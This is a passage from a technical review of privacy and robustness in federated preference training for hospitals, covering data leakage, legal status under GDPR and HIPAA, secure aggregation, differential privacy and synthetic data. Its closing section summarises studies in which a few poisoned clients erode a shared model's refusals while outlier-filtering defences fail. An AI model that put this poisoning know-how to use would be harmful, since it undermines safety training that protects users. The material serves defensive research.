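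PPO's better privacy did not lower quality in the Stack Exchange test, where its policy earned a higher reward than DPO's. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that IPO, a relative of DPO, was more likely than RLHF to make the model repeat its training data verbatim. However, most examples that a model had memorised during earlier fine-tuning stayed memorised after RLHF. If the hospitals first train on example summaries, choosing a safer alignment method later will not remove the risk of the model repeating them.

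A small follow-up suggests that the problem also affects short training with LoRA. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO for 100 steps, and the attack reached an AUROC of 0.80. Adding artificial pairs that taught the model to withhold identifiers lowered the AUROC to about 0.6, but not for every type of data. Each attack set had at most 100 training pairs, and they ran the experiment three times.

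These experiments trained on pooled data. In a federation, a user who detects a record in the shared model learns only that some hospital held it. The server can test each hospital's model separately before averaging, so it can also identify the hospital. Each local model has just been trained on only one hospital's pairs, which probably makes those pairs easier to detect.

Methods with a separate judge are not necessarily private either. The PPO figures cover only the policy, but the reward model was trained on the preference pairs, with much the same loss as DPO. In FedBis, every client receives the shared selector and could attack it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that a reward model leaks information about its preference data even when outsiders see only the answers it selects, and that the leak grows with the number of queries.

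People with access to a finished model may be able to recover training data without having a candidate record to test. *Extracting alignment data in open models*, a 2025 study, recovered significant amounts of post-training data from models with public weights. Much of it closely resembled the originals without matching them word for word, and a search for near-identical strings would have missed at least nine tenths of it. A hospital that checks its model only for exact copies of its charts could therefore badly underestimate the leak.

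### Why the label is sensitive on its own

A preference label can disclose a fact about a patient. Suppose two drafts differ only in that one sends the patient home and the other to a hospice. Anyone who knows the drafts can infer from the label where the patient probably went. At a bank, a choice between a reply that grants a loan and one that refuses it could reveal the decision.

Labels can also expose the people who give them and the people whose work they judge. If one draft in each pair is by a colleague and the other by a model, a few dozen labels show how often a clinician prefers the model's work to that colleague's. In a department with three consultants, removing names would not hide who was involved.

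In DPO, someone who knows the texts in a preference pair can tell which response was preferred from the direction of that pair's gradient. The gradient lies along a line that depends only on the texts and the model, and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that swapping the preference label reverses the gradient's direction along that line.

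Averaging gradients over a batch gives individual labels limited protection. A batch of 32 pairs has 32 unknown labels, but even a small adapter has millions of parameters, and after one step each parameter's update would give an equation in those labels. With far more equations than unknowns, an attacker who knew all the texts could in principle solve for every label. Several local steps would make this harder.

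Jiang and colleagues assume that the prompts and answers are public and only the preference is private. This assumption fits methods in which the server generates the answers and the clients score them, but it doesn't fit hospital charts.

### What the other routes disclose

Several alternatives to plain averaging send information that needs no inversion.

| Route | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| FedAvg, weighted by data | How many preference pairs each client has |
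| FedBiscuit | Each client's loss on every selector, and its group |
| FedGD | Which group each client's preferences fit best |
| FedVPA-GP | A summary of the 32-number vector that describes a client's preferences |
| Score-only exchange | A client's opinion of any answer the server sends |
| FedGRPO | Also how well each client handles each kind of question |
| MoR, May 2026 | Standardised scores, and a router that links texts to clients |
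| MoR, February 2026 | Also whole reward models and numerical encodings of inputs |

Scores can reveal a hospital's preferences, even though each is a single number, because the server chooses what the clients score. The server's operator could send a hospital many pairs of invented summaries that differ only in whether they mention a delay in treatment. The operator could then learn from the scores whether the hospital favors mentioning delays, without attacking the model.

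Anyone who holds the router in MoR can submit a text and see which client's data the text most resembles. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the router may reveal that.

Group membership reveals less detail, but it can still be informative when groups are small or their preferences are easy to describe. Text that a hospital writes for others to read, such as guidelines or synthetic cases, needs the most care. Yang, Kou and colleagues point out that such text can disclose a record word for word, whereas an attacker would have to invert a parameter update to recover a record from it.

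### Are updates and models personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. An update may therefore be personal data even though it is only a list of numbers.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case, and the Board says they should consider evidence such as the model's resistance to membership inference and reconstruction.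 If a membership inference attack on a hospital's model reached an AUROC of 0.93, the hospital would struggle to argue that the model was anonymous.

The Opinion covers models, but not the updates exchanged during training. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in its 2025 TechDispatch on federated learning that updates can also leak personal data. It is safer to treat an update as personal data unless tests support the opposite conclusion.

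A model update may be personal data for one party but not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. Their status depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. By the same reasoning, an update could be personal data for the hospital that computed it but not for a server that has no realistic way to reconstruct the records from it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

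The same judgment treats a person's opinions as closely linked to that person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court had already held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are information about both the candidate and the examiner. A clinician's label on a colleague's draft is much like such a comment, so it could be personal data about both employees even if it revealed nothing about the patient.

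If an update is personal data, the hospitals may still be able to send it under the GDPR, but they need a legal basis, a specific exception for health data, and an agreement on who is responsible for what.

### Health records and bank secrecy

In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but it has no special provision for gradients or model weights. A hospital can treat information as de-identified if it removes 18 listed types of identifier and does not know that the remainder could identify someone, or if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. The expert's assessment suits model updates better because they have no separate fields, such as names, to remove. If an update remains identifiable and an outside company runs the server for the hospitals, the company would need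 a business associate contract.

HIPAA also allows hospitals to disclose a "limited data set" for research under a data use agreement. This data set leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can include dates. American hospitals can therefore sometimes pool charts under HIPAA, and the obstacle is often the cost of cleaning free text, the terms under which patients or partners supplied the data, or the fear of a breach.

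The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will let approved applicants reuse health records for purposes that include training AI systems. Most of the rules on this reuse apply from March 2029. Applicants must work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data, so whether they can take a trained model out will again depend on whether it contains personal data.

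Bank secrecy varies more between countries. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal client secrets, while in Germany the duty rests mainly on the contract between bank and customer. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act generally requires a bank to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before it shares their private information with unaffiliated companies, with some exceptions, such as for service providers.

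Under a stricter rule, American banks that report suspected crime may not disclose a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists. If a bank trains a model on pairs of draft reports, even a label showing that an analyst approved one for filing could fall under this ban. The bank and its partners cannot waive the rule by agreement, though they could renegotiate a confidentiality clause.

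## What do the privacy protections buy, and what do they cost?

Most of the attacks in the previous section need either one hospital's update or the finished model. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware keep individual updates from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished model. Of these protections, only differential privacy lowers the model's quality, and the loss can be large when there are few clients or little data.

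### Hiding updates in a sum

Suppose three hospitals hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2 and want the server to learn only their sum. They count modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one hospital adds to its number and the other subtracts. The masks are 50 for hospitals 1 and 2, 20 for 1 and 3, and 90 for 2 and 3.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
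|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +50 +20 | 74 |
| 2 | 7 | −50 +90 | 47 |
| 3 | 2 | −20 −90 | 92 |

The numbers sent add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the correct sum. The server learns nothing from the 74 alone, because every update from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce it.

A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own mask. In SecAgg, the first practical protocol of this kind, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into the same long mask (*DisAgg*, 2026), so nobody has to send the mask. Clients also give each other shares of their secrets so that the others can cancel the masks of a client that drops out mid-round. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), SecAgg tolerates the loss of a third of the clients and less than doubles the data sent. Secure aggregation is easier with hospitals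 than with phones because the same few hospitals take part every time. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023) uses this stability to make key generation more efficient. An alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers it cannot decrypt. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) develops it for this setting.

Masking is compatible with FedAvg's weighted averaging. Each hospital multiplies its update by its number of preference pairs before masking it, and the server divides the sum of these updates by the total number of pairs, which it gets from a second masked sum. Masking the counts also hides how many pairs each hospital has.

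Secure aggregation does not reduce accuracy, but *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that its guarantee is strictly weaker than that of differential privacy. The sum can still leak information about individual updates, as the previous section showed for two hospitals. With five hospitals, any four that cooperate can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the fifth's, and no protocol that reveals the sum can prevent this. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derives an upper limit on the leak that is proportional to the number of rounds and inversely proportional to the number of clients. For the same number of rounds, that limit is 200 times as high for a hospital among five as for a phone among a thousand.

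The protocol also relies on the server sending every client the same model. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed that a server that sends different models can recover information about one client, no matter how many take part. Hospitals could catch this by comparing checksums of the models they receive.

### Trusted hardware

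Masks only let the server add up the updates, which is not enough for some methods, such as the exact averaging of LoRA products. A trusted execution environment can do these calculations without showing the updates to the server's operator. It is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its memory.

A hospital checks the environment through attestation before sending anything:

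1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded into the sealed part.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the source code its own staff have reviewed and compiled.
4. If they match, the hospital encrypts its update so that only that program can open it.

Attestation establishes which program is running and on what kind of chip, but not that the program is free of bugs or that its output is safe to release. The hospitals also have to trust the manufacturer, its signing keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by measuring timing and memory access or by tapping the hardware, and the server's operator has physical access to the machine. The Google keyboard system described in the first section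 relies on the same kind of protection for the training data themselves. Hospitals that send only updates would expose less if that protection failed.

### What differential privacy promises

Neither masks nor sealed chips limit what the finished model reveals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a medical study across institutions, notes this limit of its own secure aggregation and separately measures how much the released result reveals about individual donors.

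Differential privacy does limit it. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures, and experimenters usually set it no higher than one over the number of records. If we ignore $\delta$, someone who studies the result can raise their estimate of the odds that a given record was in the data by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. An attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 98% when it is 4. When $\varepsilon$ is 16, the odds can grow by a factor of nearly nine million, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, although real attacks may fall far short of that limit.

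Later calculations on a private result don't weaken the guarantee, so the hospitals can build as many models on it as they like. But privacy losses add up each time they use the original data again, so two releases at $\varepsilon = 1$ can amount to a weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$.

An $\varepsilon$ means little until one knows what the "unit" is.

| Unit | The two datasets differ in | What remains less protected |
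|---|---|---|
| Label | One choice between two drafts | The chart and both drafts |
| Record | One whole preference pair | People with several pairs |
| Patient | Every pair from one patient's charts | Clinicians, and the hospital's habits |
| Clinician | Every pair one clinician judged | Patients whose drafts several clinicians judged, and the hospital's habits |
| Institution | Every pair one hospital holds | Nothing specific to that hospital |

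Under record-level protection at $\varepsilon = 1$, a patient with four pairs has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 4$. A clinician who labelled 300 pairs has $\varepsilon = 300$, which provides no meaningful protection. The hospitals can easily strengthen the guarantee for patients by allowing only one pair per patient, but applying the same limit to clinicians would discard nearly all the labels.

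Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue for protecting individual records rather than whole institutions, because the people in the records need the protection and the law may require a hospital to disclose its participation anyway. They propose that each institution protect its own records and choose its own $\varepsilon$. Every update is then private before it leaves the institution, so nobody has to trust the server. This does not hide a pattern that runs through hundreds of a hospital's labels, because training is supposed to learn such patterns.

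### Protecting only the labels

Label privacy has the simplest mechanism, randomised response. For each pair, the hospital reports the true label with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ and the opposite label otherwise.

| $\varepsilon$ | Labels flipped | Signal left | Data needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.24 | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.46 | 4.7 times |
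| 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.96 | 1.1 times |

Suppose 75% of clinicians prefer the terse draft. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the reported share is $0.731 \times 75\% + 0.269 \times 25\%$, or 61.6%. The distance from an even split shrinks from 25 points to 11.6, a factor of 0.46, while the sampling error stays about the same. Halving a sampling error takes four times the data, so making up for a factor of 0.46 takes $1/0.46^2$, or about 4.7, times the data. That figure applies to close calls, where a hospital's 300 labels are worth about 64 clean ones. For a preference as clear as 75%, the factor is closer to 6.

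DPO trained on the flipped labels would also aim for 61.6% instead of 75%. PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, removes this bias. In the DPO gradient, each pair has a weight $\psi$ between 0 and 1, which is the factor $\sigma(-h)$ from the FedDPO section. PrivDPO replaces it with

$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases}\psi + \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1},\\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

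The average of $\tilde\psi$ is exactly $\psi$. When training begins, $\psi$ is 0.5, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the new weight $\tilde\psi$ is 1.08 about 73% of the time and −1.08 the rest of the time. A negative weight pushes the model towards the rejected draft.

On 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PrivDPO at $\varepsilon = 1$ ranked 63.6% of new pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% with plain label flipping. PrivDPO also protected against a simple attack that guessed labels. After ordinary DPO, the attack gained 9.8 points more on the training pairs than on new ones, but after PrivDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the difference was 0.01 points. At that stricter setting, the written answers got somewhat worse than one would expect from the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 preferred them to the non-private model's answers 48.7% of the time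 for Qwen, but only 40.2% for Pythia.

These small losses depend on having a lot of data. Dividing 161,000 pairs by 4.7 leaves the equivalent of 34,000, more than any hospital in the running example has.

Jiang and colleagues draw fresh noise each time they use a pair, so a second pass over the data would double $\varepsilon$, and they stopped after one. Federated training usually makes many passes over the same pairs. Reusing the same noisy labels seems to avoid the problem. The weight of a reversed pair is $1-\psi$, so PrivDPO's formula amounts to randomly flipping the label and then adding $1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ to the resulting pair's weight. A hospital could therefore apply the random flip once to each label, keep the result and train on it for any number of rounds with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 1$. However, the wrong labels would stay wrong, and a model trained for long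 enough may memorise them.

Label privacy does not protect the chart, so it suits only pairs written from invented charts. The hospitals also need to check the training before DPO, because practitioners often first train the model to imitate the preferred answers, which reveals the labels. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both answers equally.

### Clipping, noise and the trouble with ten clients

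The usual way to protect the whole pair is DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. For each batch of $m$ pairs, it clips any pair's gradient that is longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every entry of the sum, and divides by $m$. Clipping limits what one pair can contribute, and the noise masks that contribution. The multiplier $z$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and how often training uses the data.

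The same recipe protects a whole client if one clips and sums the clients' updates. The noise in the average is then $zC$ divided by the number of clients, or $zC/10$ for ten hospitals and $zC/10{,}000$ for ten thousand phones. For the same $z$, the hospitals' average has a thousand times as much noise relative to the largest possible signal.

The noise can overwhelm a language model's update, because random noise in $d$ entries has a total length of about $\sqrt d$ times the noise in each. With $z = 1$ and the 4.2-million-parameter adapter used by Ye and colleagues, the noise is about 205 times as long as the longest possible average update from ten hospitals. With ten thousand phones, it is about a fifth as long as the longest possible average update. Phones also require less noise because a random selection of them takes part in each round, which creates uncertainty about who was selected,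 whereas hospitals normally all take part.

Protecting individual records works better than protecting whole hospitals, because hiding one pair among hundreds takes far less noise than hiding one hospital among ten. When every hospital adds its own noise, averaging cancels part of it. With five equal hospitals, the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Liu and colleagues found that this can change whether joining is worthwhile. On road-sensor data, each client's own model did better than FedAvg when neither was private, but FedAvg did better when both had to be. A hospital that releases its model either way loses as much privacy by training alone as by joining.

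Privacy also changes which personalised methods make sense. In the same experiments, fine-tuning the shared model locally often failed to help because local training lost the benefit of averaging the noise. Methods that repeatedly sort clients into groups, such as FedBiscuit and FedGD, use some of the privacy budget each time they access the data, and Liu and colleagues found that sorting in every round could use too much of it to be practical. Their models were small and their tasks simple, so the size of these effects in language models is uncertain.

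Secure aggregation can reduce the noise further. If the server sees only the sum, each of the five hospitals can add noise with only a fifth of the variance it would need alone. This lowers the standard deviation of the total noise by another factor of 2.2, but it assumes that the hospitals don't collude. If four of them work together and subtract their own noise from the sum, the noise protecting the fifth hospital's records has only 45% of the intended standard deviation.

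### Tested losses in preference training

The measured drawbacks of record-level privacy vary widely. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at $\varepsilon = 16$, which is already a very weak guarantee. Accuracy on new pairs was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing, and training took six times as long.

Gao and Yang (2026) report milder results at $\varepsilon = 4$ in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained models on about 14,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of chatbot conversations, first by imitation and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the model's answers over the dataset's preferred ones.

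| Model | Before training | Private training | Non-private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.2% | 45.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.2% | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.3% | 30.1% | 33.9% |

The privacy protections removed between 14% and 40% of the improvement and reduced leakage less than one might expect. The membership inference attack on preference pairs described in the previous section scored 0.62 against the private Llama model and 0.70 against the ordinary one. For Qwen, the scores were 0.70 and 0.74. An $\varepsilon$ of 4 permits leaks of that size, but a hospital that gave up 13 points of quality might have hoped for more protection.

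In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) use the whole privacy budget on the reward model. They freeze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and train a single linear layer on its internal features to score answers. Training the policy then adds no privacy loss, because it uses only the private scores and never the data. With 32,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 58.9% of new pairs correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Private DPO with a LoRA adapter stayed at about 52% throughout, and private RLHF at about 53%.

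Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Cho and Sun judged the DPO and RLHF policies by whether they gave the chosen answer a higher total probability than the rejected one, which favours short answers regardless of training. They also report no non-private result alongside these figures, so the figures don't show how much the privacy protections reduced performance. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed with $\varepsilon$, which suggests that the frozen features limited it, rather than the noise.

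A private reward model can improve answers without any policy training. The base model writes several candidates and the reward model picks one. In one example from Cho and Sun, a user asked for an executive's telephone number. The reward model picked an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more. The method only works if the base model writes a good answer at least occasionally.

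In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report up to 15% better alignment at $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 5 from replacing DP-SGD with a private version of the AdamW optimiser. The idea is sensible, but the true $\varepsilon$ of their models is unclear. They explain that their way of sampling data rules out the standard privacy accounting, yet they name that accounting in their experimental setup.

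### How noise affects LoRA

An adapter has far fewer entries than the full model, so the same noise per entry adds up to less. But LoRA also multiplies two noisy matrices together. With noise $N_B$ and $N_A$, the update becomes

$$(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + N_BA + BN_A + N_BN_A.$$

The last term contains only noise and grows with the square of the noise. Freezing $A$ removes both this term and $BN_A$. It is also the simplest way to make averaging exact and keep it compatible with secure aggregation. Freezing $A$ therefore has three advantages for private training, but it reduces the adapter's capacity.

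*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026), which introduced the term reference drift, warns that noise may harm DPO more than it harms ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO's gradient is a difference between two similar quantities. The paper conjectures that the number of pairs each client needs grows in proportion to the adapter's size and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If so, halving $\varepsilon$ would quadruple the data required. The formula also divides by the square of the smallest preference margin, which is zero when training begins, so taken literally it would require infinitely many pairs.

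All the preference experiments above used pooled training data. The closest federated test, *FedMentor* (2025), added noise to LoRA adapters trained on three mental-health datasets, each standing for one client, and got results close to those of non-private training. It did not use preference data or add up the privacy loss over the rounds, so there is no total $\varepsilon$ to compare with the quality of its results.

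### Private synthetic data

The hospitals could instead spend their privacy budget once, on a synthetic dataset that anyone may then reuse. POPri, which Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, does this by turning feedback from clients into preference pairs:

1. The server writes 1,800 prompts and has a language model, the generator, produce ten texts for each.
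2. Every client receives numerical encodings of the 18,000 texts and scores each by its average similarity to the client's own data.
3. The client clips its list of scores to length 1 and adds its share of the noise, and secure aggregation gives the server only the total.
4. For each prompt, the server takes the text with the highest score as the chosen answer and the fifth-highest as the rejected one, then trains the generator on these pairs with DPO.
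5. After several rounds, the generator writes the synthetic dataset.

Choosing the lowest-scoring text as the rejected answer worked less well, because it differed too obviously from the clients' data to teach the generator much. The second-highest-scoring text would be too close in score to the highest, so noise could easily reverse their order.

POPri closed up to 58% of the performance gap between a fully private model, which learned nothing from the clients, and a non-private one. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed up to 28%, and private federated learning 3%. With POPri, clients do very little work. In a comparison by Hou and colleagues, a client uploaded 18,000 numbers per round, compared with 82 million for FedAvg, but the server needed nearly four hours of GPU time.

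The clients in these tests were tens of thousands of single documents, such as abstracts of biology papers. With only five hospitals as clients, the noise would be much larger than the scores. If a list of 18,000 scores of similar size has Euclidean length 1, each score is about 0.0075. With five clients and $z = 1$, the noise in the average is 0.2 per score, which is 27 times the score. To reduce the noise, the hospitals would have to clip each chart's scores separately and protect individual charts instead of whole institutions. If they had 10,000 charts between them, the noise would be about 1% of a typical score.

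POPri's preference pairs record which text looks more like the clients' data. They contain no clinician's judgement, so POPri could not align a model by itself, but it could supply the realistic charts that FedBis requires to a server that has none. Its main tests used 64-token passages, which are far shorter than a hospital chart.

DPPrefSyn (Gao and Yang, ICML 2026) starts from human judgements. It encodes the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt as 1,024 numbers each and takes the difference, which represents the direction of the preference. Private principal component analysis compresses this difference to 20 numbers, private clustering sorts the pairs into five groups with similar preferences, and DP-SGD fits a linear reward model to each group. A generator then writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks a group at random, with probability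 proportional to its size, and uses that group's reward model to label the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

Models trained on the synthetic pairs leaked almost nothing to the membership attack, which scored about 0.51. Their quality depended mainly on which model had written the answers. Qwen-3-4B won 86.5% of comparisons when trained on answers from another Qwen model and 51.7% when trained on answers from a Llama model. Private training on the real pairs gave 54.9%. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with 60.3% and 42.3%. Gao and Yang still found an advantage when they held the prompts or the generator equal. Even so, much of the headline gain comes from imitating a good model, which the hospitals could do without any private data.

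DPPrefSyn needs all the pairs in one place, but most of its steps rely on sums, which secure aggregation can compute. To federate it, each hospital would send one masked table of about 525,000 numbers for the compression step, describing how the 1,024 entries vary together. Each clustering step would need only 105 numbers and each reward-model step 100. The hospitals would have to add noise to all these numbers, including the group sizes, and agree on how to divide $\varepsilon$ between the steps. They would also need a text encoder that can read a whole chart, because the default one reads at most 512 tokens. With 1,500 pairs between five hospitals, a tenth of the OpenAssistant data, the noise would be roughly ten times as large relative to the sums.

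### Combinations for a handful of hospitals

Sharing fewer trainable parameters reduces the total privacy noise. Suppose five hospitals with 300 pairs each use all 1,500 in every training step, with $z = 1$. The noise in the average gradient would have a length of about 1.4 times the clipping limit for an adapter with 4.2 million parameters, but only 0.03 times the limit for a linear reward model on 2,048 features.

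In a plausible design, therefore, the hospitals jointly train a linear reward model on top of a frozen public model, using one preference pair per patient, record-level noise and secure aggregation. Each hospital then uses the reward model to choose among several drafts of its own summaries. No chart leaves its hospital, and the server needs no prompts. Nobody has tested this design on hospital data, and 1,500 pairs is a small fraction of the 32,000 that Cho and Sun used.

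If the hospitals want to train the policy itself, a low-rank adapter with $A$ frozen works best with both secure aggregation and noise, but they should expect a weak privacy guarantee or a weak model until they have many thousands of preference pairs. Trusted hardware makes sense when the server must do more than add up updates, such as checking individual updates for tampering, which the masks in secure aggregation prevent. It should be combined with record-level noise, because it does not reduce what the finished model reveals. Synthetic data are a good option if the hospitals expect to train several models over the years, because training another model on the same synthetic data causes no further privacy loss.

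Protecting each institution as a unit is not feasible with only five or ten hospitals, and none of these designs does it. A hospital that wants to keep its clinicians' general habits secret would have to leave the relevant preference pairs out of training.

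## What can one careless or hostile party do?

A hospital can spoil the shared model by accident. Suppose its software exports every preference pair with the chosen and rejected drafts swapped. Local training runs normally and the loss falls, but the update trains the model to do the opposite of what the clinicians preferred. If the hospitals pooled their data, someone would probably notice the error during cleaning, but in federated training nobody outside the hospital can inspect its data. In the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the researcher Sikha Pentyala says that current algorithms deal almost entirely with training and neglect data preparation. According to the same article, a malicious participant often looks no different from an honest one with poor data.

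### How bad labels spread

Suppose five hospitals have equal numbers of pairs, and clinicians at each prefer the terse draft 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If one hospital's annotators rush and label at random, the combined share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52. If that hospital's labels are swapped instead, the share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. In both cases, the combined labels still favor the terse draft.

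The other parties can't outvote a careless or hostile one on cases that only it sees. If one hospital treats all the burns patients, its labels are the only evidence about which burns summaries are better, and reversing them would teach the shared model to write the worse draft for everyone. Refusals are similarly vulnerable because ordinary clinical preference pairs contain few harmful requests to counteract bad examples.

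A careless or hostile client can still do damage when clients share a judge. In FedBis, bad preference pairs distort the selector, which then labels all the server's answers. FedBiscuit may contain the damage if the bad clients all end up in one of its three groups, since the other two selectors can outvote theirs. MoR sends each answer to a single client, so a faulty reward model is the only one scoring texts that resemble its own data. FedGRPO offers some protection because the server tests clients on questions with known answers before consulting them.

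### How much safety is lost?

The first measurements came from instruction tuning, not preference training. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), ten clients trained Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds, three of them on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. A classifier judged the model's replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench. The share of safe replies fell from 66.2% to 26.0% with one source of harmful data and to 11.4% with another. The conversation score hardly changed (4.19 without the bad clients, 4.14 and 4.19 with them), so a test of quality alone would not have revealed the problem.

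Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the experiment on newer models and varied the number of bad clients. With Llama-3.1-8B, 75.8% of replies were safe when all ten clients were honest, 20.8% when two were bad and 7.7% when five were, so two bad clients were enough to cause most of the drop. *Safe-FedLLM* did not test a lone bad client, so these results don't show how much harm one could do.

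For preference data, the closest test is *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied careless clients in federated DPO. Ten clients trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 16,000 prompts. In 40% of these, the prompt was harmful and the pair favoured the harmful answer. The model's compliance with AdvBench requests rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 33.9%, compared with 45.8% after training on clean data. Few hospitals would collect that much bad data by accident, so this is close to a worst case for carelessness.

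### Discarding outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the server's mean with a rule whose result a few extreme updates cannot move far. The median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, a distance filter, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. According to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Krum requires an upper limit on the number of bad clients, set in advance.

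These rules can remove an honest hospital. Suppose a parameter controls how strongly the model favours terse drafts. Four hospitals want to raise it by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. The fifth, a children's hospital whose clinicians need full summaries, wants to lower it by 1.4.

| Rule | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping −1.4 and 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Krum, allowing for one bad client | 0.9 |

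The three robust rules would give the same result if the children's hospital had sent 0 or −1,000. A real update has millions of parameters, and the trimmed mean drops a hospital's value only for the parameters where it is extreme. But those are the parameters where the hospital's preferences differ from everyone else's.

Federated learning researchers know about this weakness. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) says such rules rely heavily on honest clients having similar data. *LEAN* (2026) avoids having to tell bad clients from unusual ones by assuming that all its clients are honest.

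A common remedy is nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it before a robust rule is applied. *ByzFL* (2025), a research toolkit, includes it to reduce the differences between honest updates. In the example, averaging each update with its three nearest neighbours turns the four similar values into 0.975 and the children's hospital's value into 0.325. The trimmed mean then returns 0.975, the average of the other four hospitals' original values. Mixing makes the majority more consistent, but the children's hospital still has no influence.

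Robust rules also failed to stop the attacks on language models. In the experiment by Ye, Chai and colleagues where the share of safe replies had fallen to 26.0%, the best of six rules raised it to only 27.9%, and one rule, the median, lowered it to 23.9%. They report that existing defences improved safety by at most 4 percentage points. Their tables show a 15-point gain on a cruder keyword test, but in that case the classifier's score rose by only about 3 points.

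The attack may be hard to detect because harmful and ordinary examples both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, which makes the updates look alike. In a test with several kinds of data, Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

Personalisation may help. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyses models with a shared base and a private output layer for each client. The harm bad clients can do depends partly on how much honest updates differ, and private layers can absorb some of those differences. The children's hospital could then keep its preference for full summaries without its updates to the shared base looking like outliers.

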